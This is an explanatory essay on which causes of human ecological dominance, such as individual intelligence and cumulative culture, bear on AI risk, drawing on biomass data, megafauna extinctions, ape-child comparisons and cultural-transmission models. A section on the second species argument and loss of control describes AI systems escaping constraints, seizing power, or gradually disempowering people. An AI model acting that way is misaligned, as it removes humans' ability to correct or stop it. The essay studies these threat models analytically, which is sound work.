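# Which Causes of Human Ecological Dominance Should Be Tracked as AI Capabilities

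## What human dominance means and why AI risk arguments appeal to it

Human ecological dominance is the ability of *Homo sapiens* to prevail over other species in conflicts over land and resources, and to reshape ecosystems. Its measures include the share of the world's animal mass made up of people and their livestock, the amount of land people use, and the number of species that have died out because of humans. Ecologists and anthropologists study the topic, and since at least the mid-2010s people who worry about artificial intelligence have also drawn on it. They argue, roughly, that humans dominate the planet because they are the most intelligent animals, so a machine more intelligent than humans would end up dominating it instead. Whether that follows depends on what made humans dominant, and intelligence is only one of the possible causes.

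### How dominant humans are

Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) estimates that humans make up 36% of the combined weight of all living mammals. Livestock and pets make up 59%, and wild mammals, including whales, make up the remaining 5%. The human share is easy to check by multiplying 7.95 billion people by an average weight of 50 kilograms, children included, which gives 398 million tonnes. The wild share is less certain because researchers have population counts for only about 6% of land mammal species and estimate the rest with a statistical model. The counted species account for most of the weight, though, and Our World in Data expects the true share to differ by a few percentage points at most.

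This imbalance is recent. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild mammals on land and at sea weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, about as much as humans and their domesticated animals. Wild mammals have since fallen to about 60 million tonnes, according to the Weizmann Institute, where Greenspoon's team works, while humans and their animals have reached 1,100 million. The human side therefore gained about 900 million tonnes, far more than the 140 million that wild mammals lost. Most of the gain came from new energy supplied by fossil fuels, synthetic fertiliser and better crops.

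Comparisons with the deep past are much less reliable. A common estimate puts the total mass of all land mammals 100,000 years ago at about 120 million tonnes, but it rests on a single 2008 calculation. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that most people who repeat the number ignore its uncertainty.

Livestock alone occupies more than a quarter of the Earth's land surface, according to *Livestock–wildlife interactions*. *Circling the drain*, a review of the extinction crisis, reports that people have altered 70% of the land that plants could cover, and that the mass of land vegetation has dropped by about half since farming began. The livestock figure is firmer than the 70% figure, which depends on how broadly "altered" is defined.

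Extinctions are harder to interpret. *Circling the drain* reports that slightly fewer than 700 vertebrate species have disappeared from the wild in the last 520 years, along with an unknown number of invertebrates. *Potential plant extinctions with the loss of the Pleistocene mammoth steppe* gives the normal, or background, rate as 0.1 to 1 extinctions per million species-years, meaning the number lost among a million species in one year. Its estimates for the past 500 years range from 150 to 260. By contrast, Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, found that 102 genera, the groups one level above species, had gone extinct in 500 years. Most were mammals and birds, and very few were fishes, reptiles, amphibians, or insects and their relatives.

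### A timeline to test explanations against

These measures all describe the end of a long process, and the order of events is more useful for finding causes than today's totals. Most of the dates and population figures below come from *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene* (Waring, Wood and Szathmáry, 2024). The date of the large-animal losses and the bound on the human population at that time come from *Destructive by nature?* (Cardini, 2025).

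| Roughly when | What happened | People alive |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 years ago | Earliest *Homo sapiens*, with brains of about modern size | Unknown |
| 70,000 years ago | Spread out of Africa and across the world | 2 million or fewer |
| 50,000 to 10,000 years ago | Loss of most of the largest land animals | A few million at most |
| 10,000 years ago | Farming | 4.4 million |
| 220 years ago | Industry | 990 million |
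| Today | Continental societies, global effects | 8 billion |

The top row is the least certain. The philosopher David Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, gives the age of the species as 300,000 years. That is a reasonable date for modern brain size, because early *Homo sapiens* already had brains within the size range of living people, although the braincase kept changing shape afterwards. The population 70,000 years ago is also a guess, because Waring and colleagues give 2 million and Klotz gives a few hundred thousand.

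Even with generous error bars, this table shows that people had brains of modern size for something like 250,000 years, five-sixths of the species' existence, before large animals started to disappear. Then, within the last 10,000 years, the population grew nearly two-thousandfold with no growth in brain size. An explanation of human dominance is incomplete if it can't account for both the long delay and the speed of the change that followed.

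### Did humans kill the large animals?

The timeline depends heavily on the third row, which researchers disagree about. Of 57 species of plant-eating land mammal that weighed a tonne or more, only 11 survived to the year 1000. In *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) hold humans mainly responsible and find little support for any major influence of climate. Part of their evidence is that large animals died out while plants, invertebrates and small vertebrates mostly survived, a stronger bias towards size than in any other extinction of the past 66 million years. The losses also occurred in every kind of habitat from the Arctic to the tropics, and at widely different times in different regions. They were moderate in Africa and southern Asia, where animals had lived alongside human ancestors the longest, and nearly total in Australia and its neighbouring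 islands.

Cardini is more cautious, noting that archaeological sites with remains of these animals are rare, that the arrival of hunters is hard to tie to particular extinctions, and that the climate was swinging sharply over the same period. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* adds that direct dates for the extinctions are scarce. Cardini cites two recent modelling studies that disagree about the cause, with Stewart and colleagues blaming climate and Lemoine and colleagues blaming humans. Lemoine is also an author of the review by Svenning and colleagues, so that review and the Lemoine study should not count as independent evidence. Evidence from islands further complicates the case for a human cause. Louys and colleagues studied islands that early humans and their relatives inhabited during the Ice Age, and found no large human effect on wildlife until roughly the last 12,000 years.

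A middle position is that climate weakened these species and humans then drove them extinct. Most of them had survived earlier ice ages and thaws, which is hard to explain if climate alone caused the extinctions. Cardini points out that even a small human contribution would have been decisive if the species would otherwise have survived. On present evidence, a large human role is more likely than not, but how much climate contributed is unsettled.

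Whether humans or climate caused most of the extinctions of large animals affects which causes of human dominance look important. If humans did, then a few million foragers (half the population of modern London, by one estimate) with spears and fire were enough to remove most of the largest animals on several continents, without farms, cities or metal. If climate was the main cause, human dominance starts with farming, and large populations and heavy equipment look much closer to being necessary.

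### The second species argument

Writers on AI usually skip this history and go straight to the lesson. Katja Grace and two co-authors set out the reasoning in steps in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its long-term future):

1. Humans dominate other animals, and can drive them extinct, mainly because humans have superior cognitive abilities.
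2. So if another "species" turns up that outdoes humans in those abilities, control over what happens next will pass out of human hands, and the future will be worth only a small part of what it could have been.
3. AI will be that species.

Step 1 is a claim about the past, which anthropologists can check, and Step 3 is a forecast. Step 2 combines two separate claims. The first is that whatever gave humans their power would also give it to something else. The second is that its new holder would use that power in ways that are bad for people.

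The best-known versions of the argument differ on these points. In the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called it "the gorilla problem" and asked whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" alongside machines with substantially greater intelligence. Russell's version ties dominance most directly to intelligence. The AI researcher Richard Ngo was more careful in 2020, writing of AI becoming more capable than people at the types of tasks by which people maintain control, without specifying those tasks. Ngo also made the conclusion depend on motives, saying that humanity becomes the second most powerful species if the AI systems don't want to obey. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the smallest claim in 2024, that if advanced AI would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, then that is scary. Carlsmith called this "very far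 from airtight logic" and valued it as an intuition pump that conveys a worry in two sentences.

Ngo's wording holds up best, but it leaves the hard part unspecified. Even the standard summary has changed. The AI Impacts page refers to cognitive abilities, while *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) credits "superior cognitive and coordination abilities". Adding coordination matters a good deal, since a system could be very capable alone but work badly in a group.

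### Objections from biology

Grace and the co-authors themselves list several objections, including that human dominance may owe more to culture than to individual minds, and that intelligence does not track dominance among animals in general. Elephants are far more intelligent than moths, but nobody would say that elephants have dominated moths. "Cognitive abilities" is also a very broad term, since it covers arithmetic, and a calculator's superiority at sums doesn't let it dominate anything. Grace and Young add that powerful countries mostly do not wipe out weaker ones, and that most colonised countries eventually regained independence. That is a fair point against extinction as the expected outcome, but it is less reassuring about loss of control, since those countries often lost control for generations.

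Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues dispute the link between intelligence and extinction in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They note that the spread of land plants in the Late Devonian period changed the atmosphere and probably helped to cause a mass extinction. It removed three-quarters of all species, many of which were presumably more intelligent than plants. One species eliminates another by competing for resources, hunting it or altering the environment. They argue that none of these applies to current AI, because it depends on people for its power, chips and data centres.

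The plants show that a species can cause extinctions without intelligence, but not that intelligence doesn't help. Humans used all three of those routes, and the interesting question is why a medium-sized primate was so good at them. The point about dependence is stronger, because it concerns what AI systems can physically do rather than how clever they are. But it would weaken as people automate mines, factories and power stations, as Richards and colleagues accept.

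Klotz objects to how humans measure success. They rank species by technology and control of the environment, which humans happen to be good at, and then conclude that their own defining trait is what makes a species successful. Persistence would be a more neutral test. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and cyanobacteria at least 2.7 billion, with nothing like general intelligence. The comparison is a bit unfair, since it sets whole lineages against a single young species. The larger problem is that a species can persist without controlling its own future. Gorillas still exist, but their survival depends largely on what humans decide, and Russell warns that humans could end up in the same position with AI. Klotz does not deny that humans are dominant, only that their dominance proves intelligence is good for long-term survival.

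### Five ingredients

If "intelligence" is too broad a word for what humans have, it helps to split it into five candidate causes of human dominance. A mammoth hunt can illustrate all five.

Individual intelligence is what one mind can work out without others' knowledge, as when a hunter notices that wounded animals head for water and waits there. Cumulative culture is socially transmitted knowledge that people improve over generations until no individual could invent it alone, such as the method for making a stone-tipped spear with glue and sinew. Social coordination means acting together through shared plans, divided labour, norms and institutions. In a hunt, some people drive the herd, others wait in ambush, and everyone accepts a rule for sharing the meat. Numbers are how many people there are and how many of them are in contact. Accumulated tools are the equipment and energy sources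 people already have when the hunt begins, from spears to fire.

These ingredients are hard to separate. Cardini describes intelligence, tool use and language as traits that evolved together, and Waring and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which better group techniques produce larger groups, which develop better techniques. Still, an AI system could have a great deal of one ingredient and very little of another, which no human society has had.

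### What losing control would mean

Loss of control is a situation in which humans can no longer correct, stop or redirect AI systems. In its sudden form, a capable system with goals of its own escapes its constraints or seizes power. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that most writing on the subject has such a takeover in mind. They also summarise Kulveit and colleagues' account of a gradual form, in which AI disrupts economies, cultures and states step by step, and these drift away from human preferences until people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. On one route, Grace and Young write, humans resemble a child king who keeps the crown while his advisers make the decisions because they are better at it. On another route, events move too fast for human choices to matter.

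Chin and colleagues prefer a wider definition, in which control is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people could lose control through disruption alone, even if no AI gained control and AI abilities were far below superintelligence. The definition is too broad to serve as an alarm, since it would count a failed harvest as a loss of control. But it fits the animals better than the narrow definition does. Gorillas never had an off switch for humans, but over thousands of years, without any single decisive battle, they lost the ability to get what they needed.

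### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers have four main ways to find out which ingredients caused human dominance. One is to compare species, for instance by giving chimpanzees and children the same problems. This tests the second species argument most directly, but humans differ from chimpanzees in all five ingredients at once, and only one human species is left to study.

Comparing periods avoids some of that problem. Brain size barely changed between the first *Homo sapiens* and the first steam engines, so something else probably drove the later growth. But population, tools and institutions tended to grow together, so it is hard to tell which caused the others to grow.

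Researchers can also compare human societies of the same period. Biology is as close to constant as possible in these comparisons, and the societies differ in numbers, equipment and organisation. They also differ in geography and disease, which can easily mislead researchers. Such comparisons also have an ugly history. Cardini quotes an American general, James Carleton, who likened the destruction of Native Americans to the passing of the mammoths, as if both were natural processes.

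Experiments isolate causes best of the four because a researcher can change one factor, such as the number of people a learner can copy from, and hold the rest fixed. But the groups are small and the sessions last hours or days, while the process they model took tens of thousands of years.

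## Individual intelligence: how far one unaided mind gets

The second species argument depends more on individual intelligence than on any of the other four ingredients. If humans beat the mammoths mainly because each hunter could think, then a machine that thinks better is a direct threat. Psychologists have made a serious case for this explanation of human success, and the best-known version comes from Steven Pinker of Harvard University.

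### The cognitive niche

Apart from fruit, almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism, which is harmed by losing it. So over many generations, prey evolve speed and armour, plants evolve poisons, and the animals that eat them evolve better weapons and livers that can break down the poisons. In *The cognitive niche* (2010), Pinker argued that humans escaped this arms race by reasoning about cause and effect. Someone who understands roughly how animals behave and what smoke does can think up a trap, try it and improve it within a few days. The prey can improve their inherited defences only by natural selection, which is far slower. Pinker took the idea and its name from the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore.

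If humans caused the large-animal extinctions, the pattern fits this account, since losses were heaviest where animals had never had to adapt to human ancestors. But the pattern doesn't show where the hunters' methods came from, because a giant kangaroo would have been just as unprepared for hunters who had learned everything from their grandparents.

Pinker's main example is the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's account of an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters can tell a burrow is occupied when a certain kind of insect gathers at the entrance. They burn crusts from old termite nests, which give off heavy smoke, and seal the other exits where smoke comes out. Then they put their ears to the ground and dig where they hear movement. Once, after they had dug several empty holes, a man tied a knot in a long vine, fed it into the burrow and twirled it so that the others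 could hear where the end was. He then laid the vine along the ground to measure the distance, and they found the armadillo on the next attempt.

Pinker writes that the hunters had inherited some of this knowledge and improvised the rest. They seem to have improvised the use of the vine and inherited what they knew about the termite-nest fuel and the insects. The case for individual intelligence depends on how much they improvised, which nobody recorded. Pinker also reports that men in foraging societies don't produce as much food as they eat until they are 18, and that their output peaks at 32. If hunters mainly worked things out for themselves, a healthy 18-year-old probably wouldn't need another 14 years to reach full skill.

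Pinker's cognitive niche combines reasoning with language and cooperation, and Pinker thinks that language and cooperation each made reasoning more valuable. An inventor gains more from a clever trick if they can trade it for a favour, and they still have the trick afterwards. Citing Pinker as evidence that intelligence alone brought dominance therefore leaves out two of the theory's three parts.

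### Information capacity

*Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) gives a simpler account. It rejects "silver bullet" theories, which credit human uniqueness to one special skill such as grammar or inferring what other people think. It argues instead that all animals can store information and pass it between memory, attention and learning, and that humans have more capacity to do so.

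They collect many comparisons in support. In one standard test, an animal has to pick the odd one out of three wooden objects to find food. Monkeys needed 3,508 trials to reach 90% accuracy and chimpanzees 2,208, while children aged three to five needed about 203 and six-year-olds 96. People can memorise more than 2,500 pictures in five hours, but baboons took three to five years to learn 3,500 to 5,000. Other gaps are much smaller. When a screen briefly flashed five numerals, trained chimpanzees remembered their positions about as well as people did. With six numerals, the chimpanzees scored 65% and the people 80%, although the chimpanzees had practised for a year.

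Cantlon and Piantadosi give a mathematical reason why a modest difference in capacity matters so much. A learner has found a pattern when it can replace what it saw with a shorter rule. For example, it can store the nine letters *abbabbabb* as "*abb* three times". But no rule is shorter than a sequence of two or three items, so even a perfect learner can only memorise it. In their model, which searches for such rules, useful ones start to appear at about four or five items. An animal that can hold only three items will never notice that ABAB repeats. Analogies also need four items, as in "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar".

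They also cite a theorem from computer science. If a computer's working memory grows more slowly than log(log *n*), where *n* is the length of its input, it can recognise only the simplest class of patterns, those that a device with a fixed number of internal states could check. A little more memory can therefore make a new class of problems solvable. But the theorem is only an analogy for animals, because it concerns memory that grows as inputs get longer, and brains don't differ from one another in that way.

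The information-capacity hypothesis explains well why people can learn algebra and chimpanzees can't. It explains dominance less well, because greater capacity also makes people better at learning from each other. Cantlon and Piantadosi say this too, and regard their theory as compatible with some cultural ones. *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023) draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts, attributing human brilliance to communities that share information rather than to innate brainpower.

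### Counting neurons

If capacity is what matters, there should be evidence of it in the brain. Cantlon and Piantadosi note that the number of neurons in a species' cortex, the brain's outer layer, predicts how well the species controls its impulses and judges quantities. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues have counted about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, 16 billion of them in the cortex. They estimate that the chimpanzee cortex has roughly 6 billion. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times the human number, but fewer than 6 billion are in the cortex. Nearly all the others are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement.

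That ordering supports the theory, but pilot whales are an exception. Mortensen and colleagues estimated in 2014 that a long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice as many as a person. Researchers use different counting methods, and some dispute the whale figure. They also disagree about whether the total is the right measure. Discover's *The Long Journey to Complex Thought* holds that neuron numbers alone cannot explain human thought, and stresses that some regions grew more than others. Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that even the prefrontal cortex, which researchers once thought special in humans, seems to have grown mostly in line with a trend that all apes share. Neuron counts are a decent rough guide to intelligence among primates but a poor one for other animals.

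### Apes and two-year-olds

If humans simply had more general brainpower than apes, they should do better at every kind of task. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested this on 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans in an Indonesian care centre and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each participant did 16 tasks, for a total of three to five hours over several days.

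Ten of the tasks concerned the physical world and included tracking a reward as it changed places and choosing the larger of two amounts. The other six concerned people and included following someone's gaze and solving a puzzle after watching a demonstration.

| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks, overall** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
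| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social tasks, overall** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Judging what others see or intend | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that young children are no better than chimpanzees at understanding the physical world, but are specially equipped to learn from other people. They call this the cultural intelligence hypothesis. They argue that most of what later sets human adults apart comes from using those social skills to learn what their group already knows.

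These averages depend heavily on two tasks. Without learning from a demonstration, which took just three trials, the children's lead over the chimpanzees on social tasks falls from 38 points to 20. The tie on causality depends on a task in which participants had one try at reaching a reward with a stick, and chimpanzees beat children by 74% to 23%. Children did better on all three of the other causality tasks, which included working out from a noise where a reward was hidden, and averaged 80% against 63%. Herrmann and colleagues accept that the human speciality might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would put their results much closer to Pinker's theory.

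The children's age is a bigger problem. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were toddlers. The researchers had good reason to choose children that young, since reading, arithmetic and school had not yet shaped them. But Cantlon and Piantadosi cite an earlier argument that an ape can do anything a child can until the child is about three, so their theory also predicts a tie at two and a half. They describe a study of a two-year-old child and a two-year-old bonobo who had received similar language training since they were three months old. Over nine months, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 units of meaning to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The battery therefore can't rule out a large human advantage in general intelligence that appears later. Testing older children wouldn't settle this either, because by then they have learned so much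 from other people.

Upbringing might explain some of the social gap between children and apes. Chimpanzees walk at three to five months, and human babies at eight to twelve. Kliesch (2025), in *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans*, argues that babies who can't fetch things for themselves learn to get them through adults, which gives them a lot of practice reading faces and following hands. If so, part of the children's lead comes from their early helplessness rather than from an inborn social talent. Upbringing can't explain the whole gap, because apes that people raise with plenty of attention still don't reach a child's level.

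Human experimenters also ran all the tests, which could have favoured the children on the social tasks, where they did best. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no significant difference when apes dealt with other apes, and that the children were shyer than the apes around new people and objects. These are fair answers. But the researchers also mention that dogs, which people have bred to live with them, do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks and better on social ones. The social tasks therefore probably measure, at least in part, how well an animal is attuned to humans.

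### Stranded explorers

Explorers who ran out of supplies are a better guide to what adults can do unaided. Henrich and McElreath describe one case in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*. In 1860 Robert Burke set out with three other men, Wills, King and Gray, to cross Australia from south to north. They left their base at Cooper's Creek with five camels, a horse and twelve weeks of food. They reached the northern coast in eight weeks, but ran short of food on the way back and began to eat their animals. Gray died, and the other three got back to the base after about four months, just after the support party had left.

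They then had to live off the land, but couldn't. They tried and failed to trap birds and rats. The local Yandruwandha people often gave them fish, but the men never worked out how to catch any, although they were walking beside a creek. They did copy the use of nardoo, a fern whose spore cases the Yandruwandha made into bread. They ate plenty of it and grew steadily weaker, until Burke and Wills died.

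Nardoo contains an enzyme that breaks down vitamin B1, and a lack of that vitamin causes the disease beriberi. Burke and Wills died of malnutrition made worse by beriberi, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills*. The Yandruwandha prepared the plant to counter the enzyme. The Friends of the Australian National Botanic Gardens' *Burke and Wills and Nardoo* adds that this treatment was only partly effective, and that the Yandruwandha got the vitamins they needed from a varied diet.

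Cleverness probably could not have saved Wills and his companions. The harm from nardoo built up slowly, and Wills wrote that it satisfied his appetite and that "starvation on nardoo is by no means unpleasant" apart from the weakness. People can learn by trial and error only if they can connect a mistake with its result, and the explorers would have struggled to do so because the food that was killing them seemed to be all that kept them alive.

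The other famous case is in the Arctic. Sir John Franklin sailed in 1845 to find the Northwest Passage, with three years of food and an extensive library, and ice trapped his ships at King William Island. All 129 men died in a region where Inuit had raised children for at least 700 years (Boyd, *Culture*). Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He sought out the local Netsilik people and learned from them how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dog sleds, and his crew survived. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) use this contrast to argue against Pinker, since Franklin's men had the same brains as the Inuit and two years to work out how to survive. They accept that people are probably smarter than chimpanzees, at least at planning and causal reasoning, but conclude that this can't explain human success on its own.

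That conclusion is correct within its limits, but these expeditions are messy experiments. Burke's men were exhausted and underfed before they started to forage. Franklin's men had scurvy and possibly lead poisoning, and more than a hundred of them needed food in a place where Inuit lived in small groups. Amundsen had a far smaller crew to feed. A stranded sailor also only needs to kill enough seals, not reproduce Inuit technology, so the intricacy of an Inuit harpoon makes the task look harder than it was. Finally, people tend to retell the disasters, and without a list of all the parties that ran out of food in unfamiliar country, nobody can say how often intelligent adults fail.

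The explorers' attitudes towards Aboriginal people also mattered. The National Museum of Australia reports that the explorers met the Yandruwandha's offers of help with suspicion and sometimes hostility. Other expeditions recruited Aboriginal companions as guides, trackers and finders of food and water, according to *The Aboriginal Story of Burke and Wills* (2024), but the party that went to the coast had none. King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. They gave him food and care as well as knowledge, so we can't tell which of these saved him by comparing him with Burke and Wills.

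A deeper limitation is that in all of these cases, the explorers kept their intelligence but lost access to local knowledge. Nobody has tested the opposite case, in which the knowledge is available and the intelligence is missing. Chimpanzees would presumably not learn to sew a parka even after two winters with the Netsilik. Amundsen's men learned a whole way of living in that time, which is evidence for human intelligence as much as for Inuit culture.

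### The timing argument

Human brains reached their modern size long before humans became dominant, so brainpower alone can't explain why dominance came when it did.

Human mental ability seems to have developed long before many of its results appeared. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* (Bentz and Dutkiewicz, 2026) analyzes rows of lines, dots and crosses that people carved on 260 small objects between 43,000 and 34,000 years ago. The objects come from caves in southwestern Germany. The study's software could not reliably distinguish these sequences from the earliest protocuneiform, the forerunner of Mesopotamian writing, which dates from about 3500 BC. The carvings were not writing, and similar statistics don't prove that people used the two systems for similar purposes. Still, the signs stayed about equally complex for some 10,000 years, and protocuneiform appeared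 nearly 30,000 years after that.

Intelligence could have been necessary for human dominance but slow to pay off, without explaining when that dominance came about. Population figures count against the simplest version of this account, in which intelligence gave people a small, steady advantage that compounded over time. The population grew from 2 million people 70,000 years ago to 4.4 million at the start of farming, or about 0.001% a year. It grew by about 0.055% a year from farming to industry, and has grown by nearly 1% a year since. Steady compounding would have kept the rate constant, but it rose several hundredfold. If the starting population was instead a few hundred thousand, the first rate is a few times higher, but the overall pattern is the same.

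A better form of the reply is that intelligence let people build up something else, such as techniques or equipment, which then sped up further gains. In Pinker's explanation of science, for example, people reused mental abilities that had evolved for thinking about space and force to think about abstract subjects, as when they say that an inheritance "went to" someone. Those abilities could have existed for tens of thousands of years before people used them this way. This version fits the timeline, but it makes intelligence a precondition and explains the timing by the other ingredients, or by outside conditions such as an ice-age climate that made farming difficult.

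Brain size may be the wrong measure of intelligence, because the braincase changed shape and brains might have been rewired without getting bigger. Such rewiring could help explain the spread out of Africa, but not the changes of the last 10,000 years. People in several parts of the world took up farming independently, long after their ancestors had separated, so a late genetic improvement would have had to occur in all of them. Culture may even have come first, since *The origins of human cumulative culture* argues that advanced human thinking evolved because people already depended on culture.

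### Clever species that do not dominate

Other intelligent animals have not come to dominate other species as humans have. According to Cantlon and Piantadosi, apes, elephants and dolphins do best at tasks in which an animal has to drop a habit that has stopped working. Crows and their relatives match monkeys on many problems.

Pinker's explanation is that human ancestors had an unusual set of starting conditions, including grasping hands, upright walking, group living and a diet that included meat. Hands matter because an animal gains little from imagining a tool it can't make. A dolphin couldn't light a fire, however intelligent it was. Octopuses are clever and have eight capable arms, but most live alone and die within a few years, so they have little chance to pass on what they learn.

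Someone who thinks intelligence is decisive can answer that none of these animals is intelligent enough. If the important abilities appear only above some threshold, as the ABAB example suggests, then we can learn little from animals below it about what happens above it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, citing *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness* (Laland and Seed, 2021), gives a related argument that the combination of human mental traits could be unique even if every one of them exists in some other species. Both answers are reasonable, but they make the theory hard to test because only one living species is above the threshold.

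Neanderthals are the closest comparison to modern humans. Their brains were at least as large as those of living people, and they made tools, used fire and hunted big animals. Yet Boyd and colleagues note that earlier humans, including Neanderthals, never spread beyond Africa and the temperate parts of southern Eurasia. Neanderthals also lived alongside mammoths for hundreds of thousands of years without wiping them out. Their minds may have lacked something that a skull can't reveal, but if they didn't, a human-sized brain was not enough for ecological dominance.

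## Cumulative culture: how knowledge builds up over generations

Many anthropologists think later humans pulled ahead of the Neanderthals because they built up a much larger stock of shared knowledge. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the idea goes back at least to 1714, when Bernard Mandeville credited human achievements to time and collective effort rather than genius. Its best-known modern defender, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that the products of cumulative culture, rather than individual intelligence, let people live in so many habitats and dominate most of the animals there. Clarke and Heyes are sympathetic to this view in *The swashbuckling anthropologist* (2016), although other critics have found problems with some of Henrich's examples.

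### How the ratchet works

The psychologist Michael Tomasello and colleagues compared cumulative culture to a ratchet, which turns forward but can't slip back. The process has four steps: invention, selective copying, retention and combination. Someone invents a technique, such as sharpening a stick to make a spear. Other people see several kinds of spear in use and copy the one that kills the most animals. They keep making it that way and show their children how, so nobody has to invent it again. Later, someone combines two existing techniques by fixing a stone edge to the stick. The new spear then goes through the same steps.

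Individual cleverness matters most when a good idea is new. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, explain that selective copying is weak while a good idea is rare, because few people have seen it and can compare it with the alternatives. Once many versions are in use, copying the best one accounts for more of the improvement. Even dinner forks and paper clips went through a series of worse designs first.

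*Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) simulates these steps to see which matters most. Each simulated group starts with two of ten possible basic techniques and goes through 5,000 events. In each event, the group invents another basic technique, combines two that it has, modifies one, or loses one. Modifications are random and often make a technique worse, but the group is more likely to lose its less useful techniques, so the average technique still improves.

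The rate of loss made the biggest difference, combination and modification made less, and invention from scratch made hardly any. So in this model, a group that rarely forgets will overtake a more inventive group that often forgets.

### Why accurate copying matters

Forgetting is so damaging because it leaves people less time to improve a skill or combine it with something else. Suppose one person teaches a skill to one learner, who later teaches one more, and the skill survives each handover 90% of the time. After 20 generations there is a 12% chance that anyone still knows it. If it survives 99% of the time, the chance is 82%. On average the skill lasts about 10 generations in the first case and 100 in the second. Real groups have many teachers and learners, and Lewis and Laland cite earlier work by Magnus Enquist and colleagues which found that a technique's lifetime rises exponentially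 with the accuracy of copying.

People copy well but not perfectly. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people resized a picture of a handaxe to match the previous person's version. Their errors were about 3%, close to the smallest difference in size that people can see. When people made clay figurines, the errors were about 8% for experts and 15% for everyone else.

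Lewis and Laland conclude that a small gain in fidelity can be enough to start cumulative culture. In their model, every event adds or removes one technique, so the total can keep growing only if losses make up less than half of events. A group could end up with about 1,000 techniques after 5,000 events if 40% of them were losses, but it would keep falling back to almost none if 60% were. But this sharp threshold follows from the model's design, which sets the rate of loss directly and leaves out the teachers and learners.

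*Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman, 2025) models how knowledge is copied from one learner to the next. The setup is like a game with a bag of coloured balls, 70% red, 20% blue and 10% green. The first player draws one ball, estimates the proportions and sends the estimate to the next player. The message can carry only a limited number of bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer. The next player starts from whatever got through, draws another ball and passes on a new estimate.

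After 20 generations, players who could send fewer than about 7 bits did worse than the first player had done alone. Sending two or three bits was even worse than sending none, because a garbled message can leave the next player confident in a wrong estimate. Between about 7.5 and 10 bits, estimates often got worse for a few generations, recovered and then levelled off. Above 10 bits, estimates kept improving, almost as fast as with perfect communication.

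The curve is smooth but very steep in the middle, where a fraction of a bit can determine whether knowledge keeps growing or stalls. This means the two models disagree less than they seem to, since in both a modest improvement in communication can have very large effects without a big change in the brain. The main difference is that a smooth curve would give some warning, because performance starts to rise before it takes off. The bit counts mean little outside the game, because nobody has measured how many bits a chimpanzee mother passes on to her infant.

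Cumulative culture also depends on more than fidelity. In a variant of the game, learning from the more successful members of the previous generation partly made up for poor communication. For simple objects, such as a pot whose shape shows how to make it, experiments have found that people can improve a design over generations without copying each other's exact methods.

### Children, chimpanzees and capuchins

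If cumulative culture depends on accurate copying, children should build on each other's solutions where other primates don't. Dean, Kendal and colleagues tested this in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), using a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the one before. Sliding a door sideways released a piece of carrot. Pressing a button let the door slide further and released some apple, and turning a dial then released grapes. Children got stickers instead, with better ones at each stage. Two individuals could work on the box at once while the others watched.

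| | Children aged 3–4 | Chimpanzees | Capuchins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 35 | 33 | 22, then 18 a year later |
| Time with the box | 2.5 hours | 30 hours | 53 hours |
| Reached stage 2 only | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Reached stage 3 | 15 | 1 | 0 |

The researchers also trained one female from each of four more chimpanzee groups to complete all three stages. The other chimpanzees in those groups could watch an expert, but they did little better.

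The researchers counted 23 cases of children teaching each other, such as telling another child which button to push, and 215 cases of a child giving away a sticker. They saw neither teaching nor voluntary gifts of food among the chimpanzees and capuchins. All 15 children who reached the last stage had been taught, had received gifts, or had mostly copied others. This was true of only one of the eight who never solved the first stage. The researchers also tested several other explanations for the animals' failure, such as theft by other group members or dominant animals hogging the box, and found little support for them.

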